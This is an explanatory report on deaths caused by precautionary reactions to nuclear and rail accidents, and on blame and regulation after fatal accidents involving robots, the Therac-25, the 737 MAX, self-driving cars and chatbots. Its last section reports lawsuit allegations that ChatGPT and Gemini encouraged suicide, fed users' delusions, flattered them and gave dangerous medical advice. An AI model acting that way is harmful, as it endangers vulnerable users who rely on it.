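In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within 14 months the country had shut all its reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. Power companies imported more fossil fuel and charged households more. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated how many people died because they could afford less heating.

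The economists used the fact that prices rose much more in some regions than in others.

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity before 2011 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Each region had a single electricity supplier that needed the government's permission to raise prices, so prices jumped on different dates in different places. The economists found that households used less electricity after a jump and cut back most in winter, when most Japanese homes rely on electric heating. They then examined monthly deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014 to see whether very cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive.

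Researchers calculated that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in cities that hold 28% of Japan's population. From this, they estimated a national total of over 4,500. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people. A 2019 version of their paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

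The shutdown may not have caused all of those deaths. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no reactors, so part of the increase elsewhere would probably have happened anyway. Tokyo's supplier owned the wrecked power station and could not have restarted the reactors there whatever the government decided. The national total is also based on the assumption that the rest of the country responded to prices as the big cities did. However, the estimate covers only the effect of prices, so it leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution.

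The comparison with 130 deaths also depends on how deaths from the evacuation are counted. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have linked more than 2,000 deaths to evacuation and displacement. If those count as harm from the accident, the accident's toll exceeds the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities, but not the national estimate of deaths from higher electricity prices. If they count as harm from the reaction, the case against the reaction becomes much stronger. Some of the evacuation was clearly necessary, so it is hard to attribute the deaths entirely to either the accident or the reaction.

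Japan had good reason to inspect its other reactors after Fukushima, but it did not restart any of them under its new safety rules until August 2015. Such a long pause was expensive because nuclear power had supplied almost a third of the country's electricity.

### Coal in place of German reactors

Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors soon after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly records from power stations and a machine-learning model to predict how much electricity each of the other stations would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Comparing this prediction with actual output showed that the reactors were replaced mostly by coal power and imported electricity.

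The economists then estimated the harm from the extra smoke and put a money value on the deaths. They put the cost of the closures to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An early draft gave a higher figure, about $12 billion. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a blog post, quotes the draft's estimate of 1,100 excess deaths a year. Those deaths accounted for over 70% of the $12 billion, or around $7.6 million per death, in line with the values American regulators use.

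The figure for these deaths is an estimate based on research into how death rates vary with pollution, not a direct count. It would be wrong if that relationship were different in Germany. The closures may also have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar farms faster. If so, some of the power that replaced the reactors was clean, and a model of how existing stations run would not include that effect.

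It is also unclear how much of Germany's retreat from nuclear power was due to Fukushima. An earlier government had already agreed to phase out nuclear power by the early 2020s, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010. The accident led her to restore roughly the old timetable.

Whether the closures were excessive also depends on the chance of a nuclear accident in Germany. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors, about the number Germany had closed by the end of 2017, would have a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, closing them would avoid an expected loss of €0.5 billion a year. Two accidents are too few to give a precise rate, but even at the top of the 95% confidence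 interval, the expected loss is only €1.8 billion a year. This supports the view of Jarvis and colleagues that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger considerably to think the closures worthwhile. The closures would be worthwhile if an accident cost more than about €800 billion and the risk were also at the top of its range.

### Reactors never built after Chernobyl

The largest estimate of harm from the reaction to an accident concerns nuclear reactors that were never built. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the Soviet Union in April 1986, the number of reactors operating worldwide almost stopped growing. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), calculates how many more reactors there would have been if growth had continued.

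They compared yearly growth before and after the accident in 34 countries and found that countries added an average of about 0.3 fewer reactors a year afterward. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to 389 missing reactors, more than the 363 that existed in 1985. They then used satellite data to compare haze over the nearest city before and after a nuclear plant opened. Haze fell by about a fifth, even with China left out, which is a lot for one power station. From this they estimated that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life, and that the missing ones would have saved 318 million.

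This figure is too high for several reasons. A reactor takes years to plan and build, so a fall in openings around 1986 partly reflects decisions that companies made in the 1970s. The calculation counts 173 missing reactors in the United States as effects of Chernobyl, although nobody had ordered one there since 1978. It also multiplies a benefit per plant by a number of reactors, although many plants have several. If the typical plant has two, the total should be about half as large. Finally, it counts as many life-years saved for a reactor that would have opened in 2020 as for one that would have opened in 1987.

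Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the figure literally. They also say they cannot measure the main benefit of having fewer reactors, which is fewer meltdowns.

The conclusion could hold even if the estimate is very wrong. About 30 people died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, and a UN-backed report in 2005 projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. If each of them lost 20 years, that would be 80,000 life-years. Estimates that cover the whole of Europe are several times higher. But even if the figure of 318 million is a hundred times too large, the missing reactors would have saved over 3 million life-years. It is harder to determine how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as only one factor in the industry's troubles, and the American record supports this.

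### Slow trains after Hatfield

People often cite the Hatfield derailment as another example. On 17 October 2000 a rail broke under an express train north of London, and four people died. The rail had fine cracks of a kind that can spread until the metal shatters. Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's tracks, feared that hundreds of miles of track had the same fault, so it imposed speed restrictions across the country. *Remembering Hatfield*, by the rail industry's safety body RSSB, says it took more than two years of rail replacement to get back to normal.

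Railway Gazette warned at the time that the disruption would drive passengers back to the roads, where more than twice as many people died on an average day as had died at Hatfield. Some extra road deaths very probably followed, as they did when Americans drove instead of flying after September 2001. But nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how many, so the common claim that the restrictions killed more people than the crash is unproven.

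Around 2000, nearly three people died in cars in Britain for every billion kilometres that drivers and passengers travelled. At that rate, moving 1.5 billion kilometres of travel from trains to cars would have killed about four people. That distance was about 4% of a year's rail travel, so the claim is believable. But many passengers who switched would have made long journeys on motorways, which are much safer than other roads, and other rail passengers would have stayed at home instead of driving.

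Before Hatfield, derailments caused by broken rails had killed only two people in Britain since 1967. That record suggests trains could have kept running at normal speed for a few months at little risk. However, engineers had found the same cracking in rails less than a year old, which made the past a less reliable guide. Railtrack was right to look for more cracks, but it had lost many of the engineers who could have judged which ones were dangerous. The trade magazine Passenger Transport notes that people thought the restrictions covered too many places and slowed trains too much. If Railtrack had known its track better, it could probably have slowed far fewer trains.

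### Why these losses attract so little attention

If higher electricity prices did kill 4,500 people in Japan over four years, those deaths were fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly five million there in that time. Doctors would have recorded them as heart attacks, strokes and pneumonia, and no family could have known that cheaper electricity would have saved their relative. Deaths like these cannot produce what policy researchers call a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that makes people demand action. Experts expected the Three Mile Island accident to kill about one person, and the Kemeny Commission took more than 150 depositions and collected about 300 cubic feet of documents on it.

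The public also knows little about the harm done by the alternative. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* quotes Jarvis and colleagues as saying that few people understand how much harm local air pollution does. Someone who doesn't know that coal smoke kills people will see closing a reactor as purely a gain in safety.

Officials have reasons to choose the visible precaution too. During the Three Mile Island accident, the federal health department had a manufacturer produce potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, and urged Pennsylvania to make it widely available. The state refused. Guidelines recommended the drug at a radiation dose of 10,000 millirems, and nobody outside the plant could have received more than about 80. State officials also worried about side effects and panic. The Washington Post's headline was "Power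 Firm, Pennsylvania Reject Anti-Cancer Medicine". Railtrack faced similar pressure after Hatfield, because two earlier crashes had led ministers to demand safety at any cost. Newspapers would have blamed the company for another derailment but not for a motorway crash.

A retreat from a technology also benefits some groups, and they are easier to organise than the people it harms. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40% relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle, though the result is only weakly significant. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power. They did not talk more about health or clean air, which suggests that they were defending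 coal jobs.

European leaders have begun to regret the retreat from nuclear power, mainly because of energy prices and security. Its share of Europe's electricity has fallen from about a third in 1990 to about 15%. According to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called the retreat a "strategic mistake" after war in the Middle East exposed Europe's dependence on imported fuel.

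### The disasters that rules may have prevented

None of these studies counts the accidents that stricter rules prevented, and one avoided disaster could make up for a lot of lost electricity. American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years before the meltdown at Three Mile Island and have run for roughly 4,500 since without another. This is some evidence that better training and inspections worked, though not strong evidence, because even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown in those 5,000 reactor-years would have had a 10% chance of coming in the first 500. The new rules probably helped, since they dealt with the mistakes that had turned a stuck valve into a meltdown, but we can't tell from the accident record how much.

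Good rules may also have prevented further retreats from nuclear power. If a second American reactor had melted down in the 1980s, the public might have insisted on closing many of the others. The benefits of the rules would then include the clean electricity those reactors have produced since. Koomey and Hultman add that some of the industry's extra costs after 1979 may have been the price of making reactors safe, which companies had not been paying before.

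This is a good defence of rules that make reactors safer, but a much weaker one of decisions to close reactors or stop building them. Stopping construction can increase the risk from the reactors that remain. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors rose by almost four years more in democracies than in other countries, as governments kept old ones running past their planned retirement. In their analysis of incident reports, older reactors and older designs had more accidents. This objection does not apply to Germany, which closed its old reactors as well.

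## Who was blamed when robots, software and self-driving cars first killed people?

Investigators mainly blamed human mistakes for Three Mile Island, but regulators changed the equipment as well as the training. When an automated machine kills somebody, there is usually a person nearby who should have been watching it or who entered a forbidden area, and employers, manufacturers and prosecutors have often blamed that person. But the measures most likely to prevent another death were usually changes to the machine or to how a company ran it, and several came only after further accidents had made it hard to believe that person was to blame.

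### Industrial robots

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, was probably the first person killed by a robot. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey storage machine with one-ton carts that had mechanical arms. In January 1979 the machine was giving wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, and Williams climbed up, as instructed, to fetch some by hand. A cart came up behind him and its arm struck his head.

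The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983) reports that a jury awarded Williams's family $10 million against the machine's maker, Litton, which insisted that its equipment was not at fault. Litton then settled without admitting negligence. It also tried to recover the money from Williams's employer, Ford, arguing that Ford had not sent him for training and had let him in while a safety lockout was off. The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected this claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) without deciding whether Ford was to blame. American workers' compensation laws generally stop a family from suing an employer over a death at work, so Litton was the obvious target, and the verdict doesn't prove that jurors thought the design was worse than Ford's conduct.

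Kenji Urada, a repairman at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan, died in July 1981 after climbing over a safety fence around a robot that was still switched on. Its arm pushed him into a grinding machine. Factory robots of that period repeated a programmed movement whether or not anybody was in the way, which is why they needed fences and cut-off switches. A legal scholar quoted in *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) was therefore wrong to write that the robot had worked out that pushing Urada was the best way to remove a threat. The International Labour Organization cited a Japanese death in 1981 and attributed most robot accidents to human error, but it also asked designers to build in more protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

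Japan's labour ministry issued robot safety rules in June 1983, about two years after Urada's death. Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, in *Labor Law*, thought the rules came late. Employers had to put up fences or similar barriers, give workers a way to stop a robot in an emergency, and normally switch it off before anyone inspected or repaired it. The last requirement addressed the cause of Urada's death, since he had gone to repair a live robot and a fence alone had not kept him out. But Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that Japanese robot accidents still happened most often when people went in for maintenance or inspection.

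In July 1984 a robot killed an operator at an American die-casting plant. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, called this the first publicly documented case in the country, although the Williams verdict had come a year earlier. They wrote that the victim's own behaviour may have been the main cause, because he had been warned in training not to go near the robot while it was running.

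But their account gives at least as much reason to blame the workstation. The safety rail left gaps of 19 and 32 inches that a person could walk through. The robot pinned the man against a steel pole meant to stop the arm if it swung wildly, and kept pressing on his chest. Neither he nor his managers had noticed that the back of the robot could trap somebody against the pole. Afterwards the company replaced the rail with a fence that covered the gaps.

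The American safety standard for robots was still a draft when he died. The industry published it in 1986 as a voluntary standard, and the federal workplace-safety agency has relied mainly on its general machinery rules. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. That is low for such a common technology, so the general rules and voluntary standard may have been enough.

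### The Therac-25

Software can hide the cause of an accident even from the people who built the machine. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed 11 of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed how these machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

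| Date | Hospital | First explanation | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | AECL said it was not possible | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | A faulty switch | Died of cancer, with severe damage to the hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | "Cause unknown" | Recovered with a minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | An electric shock | Died after five months |
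| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A software fault | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | A second software fault | Died in April, already terminally ill |

AECL's reassurances made it harder for hospitals to connect these cases. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL modified the switches and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault. Staff at Yakima relied on this claim when they decided the machine could not have burned their patient. They x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks on her skin. AECL told them it knew of no similar injuries, and the physicist at Tyler said he later got the same answer.

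That physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator to find what had triggered the overdoses. The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a metal target and passed through a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. Both times, the operator had typed "x" by mistake and quickly changed it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed most changes made during that time. One part of the software moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient then received a massive overdose concentrated on a small area. Experienced operators were more likely to trigger the fault because they typed faster.

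The overdose of January 1987 came from a different fault. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was above zero. The counter went up by one each time a test routine ran, but it could not go above 255, so every 256th time it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give a command at that moment.

An older model, the Therac-20, also had the first fault but never injured anyone. It had separate electrical circuits that blocked the beam, so when students at a Chicago clinic made the same kind of typing corrections, they only blew fuses. AECL had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. This comparison is the best evidence that the main cause was removing the backup, since programmers will always make some mistakes.

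The FDA declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective on 2 May 1986, the day after the first patient died from an overdose, but let hospitals keep using it while its manufacturer, AECL, prepared changes. AECL had already told hospitals to disable the key operators used to correct typing errors, which prevented one way of triggering one fault. In February 1987, after the sixth overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment. AECL then added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software, and an independent check on the turntable's position. A consultant for the Hamilton hospital had recommended such a check in September 1985, and it would probably have prevented at least the last overdose.

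Hospitals had no legal duty to report injuries from medical devices, and the FDA did not hear about the Marietta case until after the Tyler cases. Government auditors found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report them. This addressed one cause of the delay, because a regulator who had known about the first three injuries would have had reason to suspect the machine.

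### The Boeing 737 MAX

Thirty years after the overdoses, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where machines still had hardware backups, software often controlled those too. In the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Many people nevertheless blamed the airline's maintenance and its pilots, partly because another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely.

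The FAA's first response also focused on pilots. It ordered airlines to tell pilots how to switch off the motor that MCAS used to move part of the tail. In December its analysts estimated that without a software fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. They assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

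Less than five months after the previous crash, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the motor as instructed, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed, and they switched the motor back on. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, after most other regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down.

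In December 2020, 26 months after the first crash, Congress passed a law on how the FAA certifies aircraft. It required manufacturers to tell the agency about systems that could change an aircraft's path without the pilot's input, and required the agency to revisit its assumptions about how pilots react. These provisions addressed the cause well. The criminal cases are harder to judge. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion over a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and about 70% of the money went to its airline customers. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA over training, and a jury acquitted him.

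### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

Joshua Brown died in Florida on 7 May 2016, when a lorry turned across the path of his Tesla. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but relies on the driver to keep watching the road. Neither Brown nor the car braked. News reports often describe his death as the first involving Autopilot, though Schneier and Ottenheimer date the first known death to January 2016.

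A rumour soon spread that Brown had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it, according to *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, found no defect in the car, but the NTSB criticised the design for letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods. In December 2023, seven and a half years after Brown's death, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their checks on drivers' attention, following a long NHTSA investigation.

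Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her. The operator behind the wheel had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to leave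 the emergency to the operator. The company had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

A car braking hard on a dry road can stop from 45 mph in about 30 metres. If the brakes had responded at once, braking 1.5 seconds before the impact would have saved Herzberg. Braking 1.2 seconds before it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph, a speed pedestrians usually survive. So even after the software's earlier mistakes, she might have survived if not for the rule against braking late.

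Uber had also made it more likely that nobody would be watching. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019), and its testing unit had no separate safety division. The company could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It still named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

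Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly responsible, since the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But punishing her did little to keep the next operator alert through hours of uneventful driving. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

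Uber made the most useful changes itself. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The city of Tempe replaced a decorative brick path on the central reservation, which looked like a pedestrian route, with rocks.

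Public authorities did less about the cars. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, but by November 2019 the state still had no safety-focused process for approving other companies' tests. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety assessments, which NHTSA would then evaluate. Submitting them was voluntary at the time and still was in early 2026.

### Why the driver gets more of the blame

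Awad and colleagues tested whether the reaction to Brown's death reflected a general tendency by asking people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The machine's scores combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

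When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no significant difference between humans and machines. In the first study, of 786 participants, human drivers who wrongly swerved into the pedestrian received blame scores of about 86 out of 100, and machines about 82. Drivers who had done nothing wrong scored about 20.

The results changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, as in the Brown and Herzberg crashes. In the second study, a machine driving alone received a blame score of 75.6. With a human supervising, its score fell to 59.5, while the human scored about 70. When the human drove and the machine supervised, the human scored about 73 and the machine 48.5. The machine had made the same mistake each time, so sharing the task with a human reduced its blame. People did not see the machines as less competent, so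 perceived competence does not explain the lower scores.

In a third study, the car had to hit either one person or five, and the difference between humans and machines disappeared, so the effect may depend on how a crash happens. Participants also judged short written descriptions, whereas jurors hear evidence for days.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards the makers of faulty automated cars, and that federal safety rules might work better than lawsuits. A Miami jury's verdict in August 2025 supports only part of this. The case concerned a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The Tesla's driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jurors assigned him 67% of the blame and Tesla 33%, much as the experiments would suggest, but they also ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment.

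### Punishment for hiding an accident

In June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems, the worst of them within a day. The agency used its existing powers and set no standard for how well a car must drive, but the order made hiding a crash much riskier for a company.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then treated the collision as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

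Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also said the company had not shown it that part of the video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of its cars and misrepresentation. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor connection, and had not mentioned the dragging when the video failed to play properly.

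Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company recalled 950 cars to fix the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

Uber had faced no criminal charge over a death, but Cruise was charged over its false report about a woman's injury in a crash that another driver had started. There was reason to punish the false report even though it did not hurt the woman, because regulators can't investigate a fault they don't know about. The Therac-25 shows the danger of a manufacturer telling each customer that nobody else has had a problem. Losing its permits and the trust of officials hurt Cruise much more than the fines, which were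 small for a company of its size.

### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

People most readily blame the driver, and a driverless car has none. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the company instead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an approved car drives itself and protects the person inside from prosecution for its driving. Parliament passed it in response to a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that propose legal reforms, rather than a death in Britain.

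The early deaths in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars did little to test such rules. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed to turn, and another driver then ran over him and fled. Neither was a first fatality in the sense used here, because few people attributed either death to the robotaxi. People were angrier at the company when a Waymo killed a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in October 2025, and a city supervisor called for letting local voters decide whether robotaxis could operate. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

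Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even a fleet that had killed nobody would need to drive about twice that far to show from deaths alone that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Injuries are more common, so they give better evidence. Waymo calculated that its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities. The company did the analysis itself, but the crash counts come from reports that NHTSA's order requires, so outsiders can check them. The order has therefore helped to show that a technology is safe as well as to find its faults. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

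### How safe people want automated cars to be

If Waymo's figures are right, its cars are much safer than many experts thought automated cars needed to be before going on sale. A 2017 RAND Corporation study estimated that allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years. Much of the benefit would come from the cars improving faster once on the road.

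Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a representative sample of Americans how much safer than average a taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Of the 1,745 people who gave usable answers, half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

Part of the reason is that people overrate their own driving. The same participants estimated how many accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Those who thought they were safer drivers also demanded a safer automated car, which makes sense if they were comparing it with their own driving. Participants couldn't answer that they were worse than average, so Shariff and colleagues ran a second study in which 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers.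 These rankings still predicted how safe people wanted the car to be, though less strongly.

People in the first study were also more willing to accept a human driver than an automated car if each was 75% or 90% safer than average, but there was no clear difference at 10% and 50%. All these answers concern imaginary rides. By spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. This shows that many people will use an automated car once it's available, but not that they would accept a less safe one, because Waymo's reported safety would also meet a demanding standard.

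Surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, suggest that the deaths of 2018 had a limited effect on public opinion. The share of Americans who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car changed as follows.

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after Herzberg's death | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

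With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise in 2018. Herzberg's death may not explain all of it either, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after she did. Fear was also lower in April 2018 than in early 2017, so the December survey may have been taken at an unusually optimistic moment. The surveys show no lasting collapse in support like the one some people expected.

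### Federal law

Congress was already considering a law on self-driving cars when Herzberg died. In September 2017 the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have allowed many more of them on the road and stopped states from setting their own rules for how the cars performed. A similar bill stalled in the Senate. Several senators had already objected to its safety provisions days before the crash, and Herzberg's death probably strengthened the opposition. It may have helped to block a permissive law without leading to a stricter one.

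By early 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on automated driving. House members were drafting a bill that would require each developer to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that its vehicle is safe enough to use. This resembles the compulsory assessment that the NTSB had asked for in 2019. In return, each manufacturer could sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year, rather than 2,500, that were exempt from some existing standards, such as those that assume a steering wheel. The companies, like the early airlines, also wanted a single set of national rules.

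## How have lawmakers and courts responded to deaths linked to chatbots?

When someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, people disagree about whether the chatbot contributed, whereas nobody disputes that Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg. Families point to what the chatbot wrote, while companies blame the user's illness. Lawmakers in several American states acted without waiting for a verdict.

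### The deaths

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations, largely about climate change, with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow, who stayed anonymous, believed he would still be alive if not for the chatbot. News outlets around the world repeated the story of what was arguably the first death from conversational AI. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called it a serious precedent, and the app's maker added a crisis message, but the case led to little else. The family did not sue, and the maker was a small foreign company.

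Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Another Character.AI user, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado, had died three months before Setzer, but few people heard of her until her family sued in September 2025.

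Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, and the court dismissed it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled with families in other states, kept the terms private and did not admit liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

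Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, the first such case against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and encouraged him to end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued.

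That same August, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Fortune (2025) called this the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide.

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, 36. The suit alleges that the chatbot Gemini drew Jonathan into a delusion that it was his captive wife (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). He allegedly went armed to a location near Miami airport to intercept a lorry that never came, and killed himself days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

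By July 2026, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other harm, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Some newer suits concern deaths other than suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT advised a woman on how to stop taking the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

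### What the families have to prove

Most of the suits treat the chatbot as a defective product. Under strict product liability, a maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was careful. A design is defective if, for example, its dangers outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. The petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the features of ChatGPT that plaintiffs object to, including its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, the way it presses users to continue the conversation, and its sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

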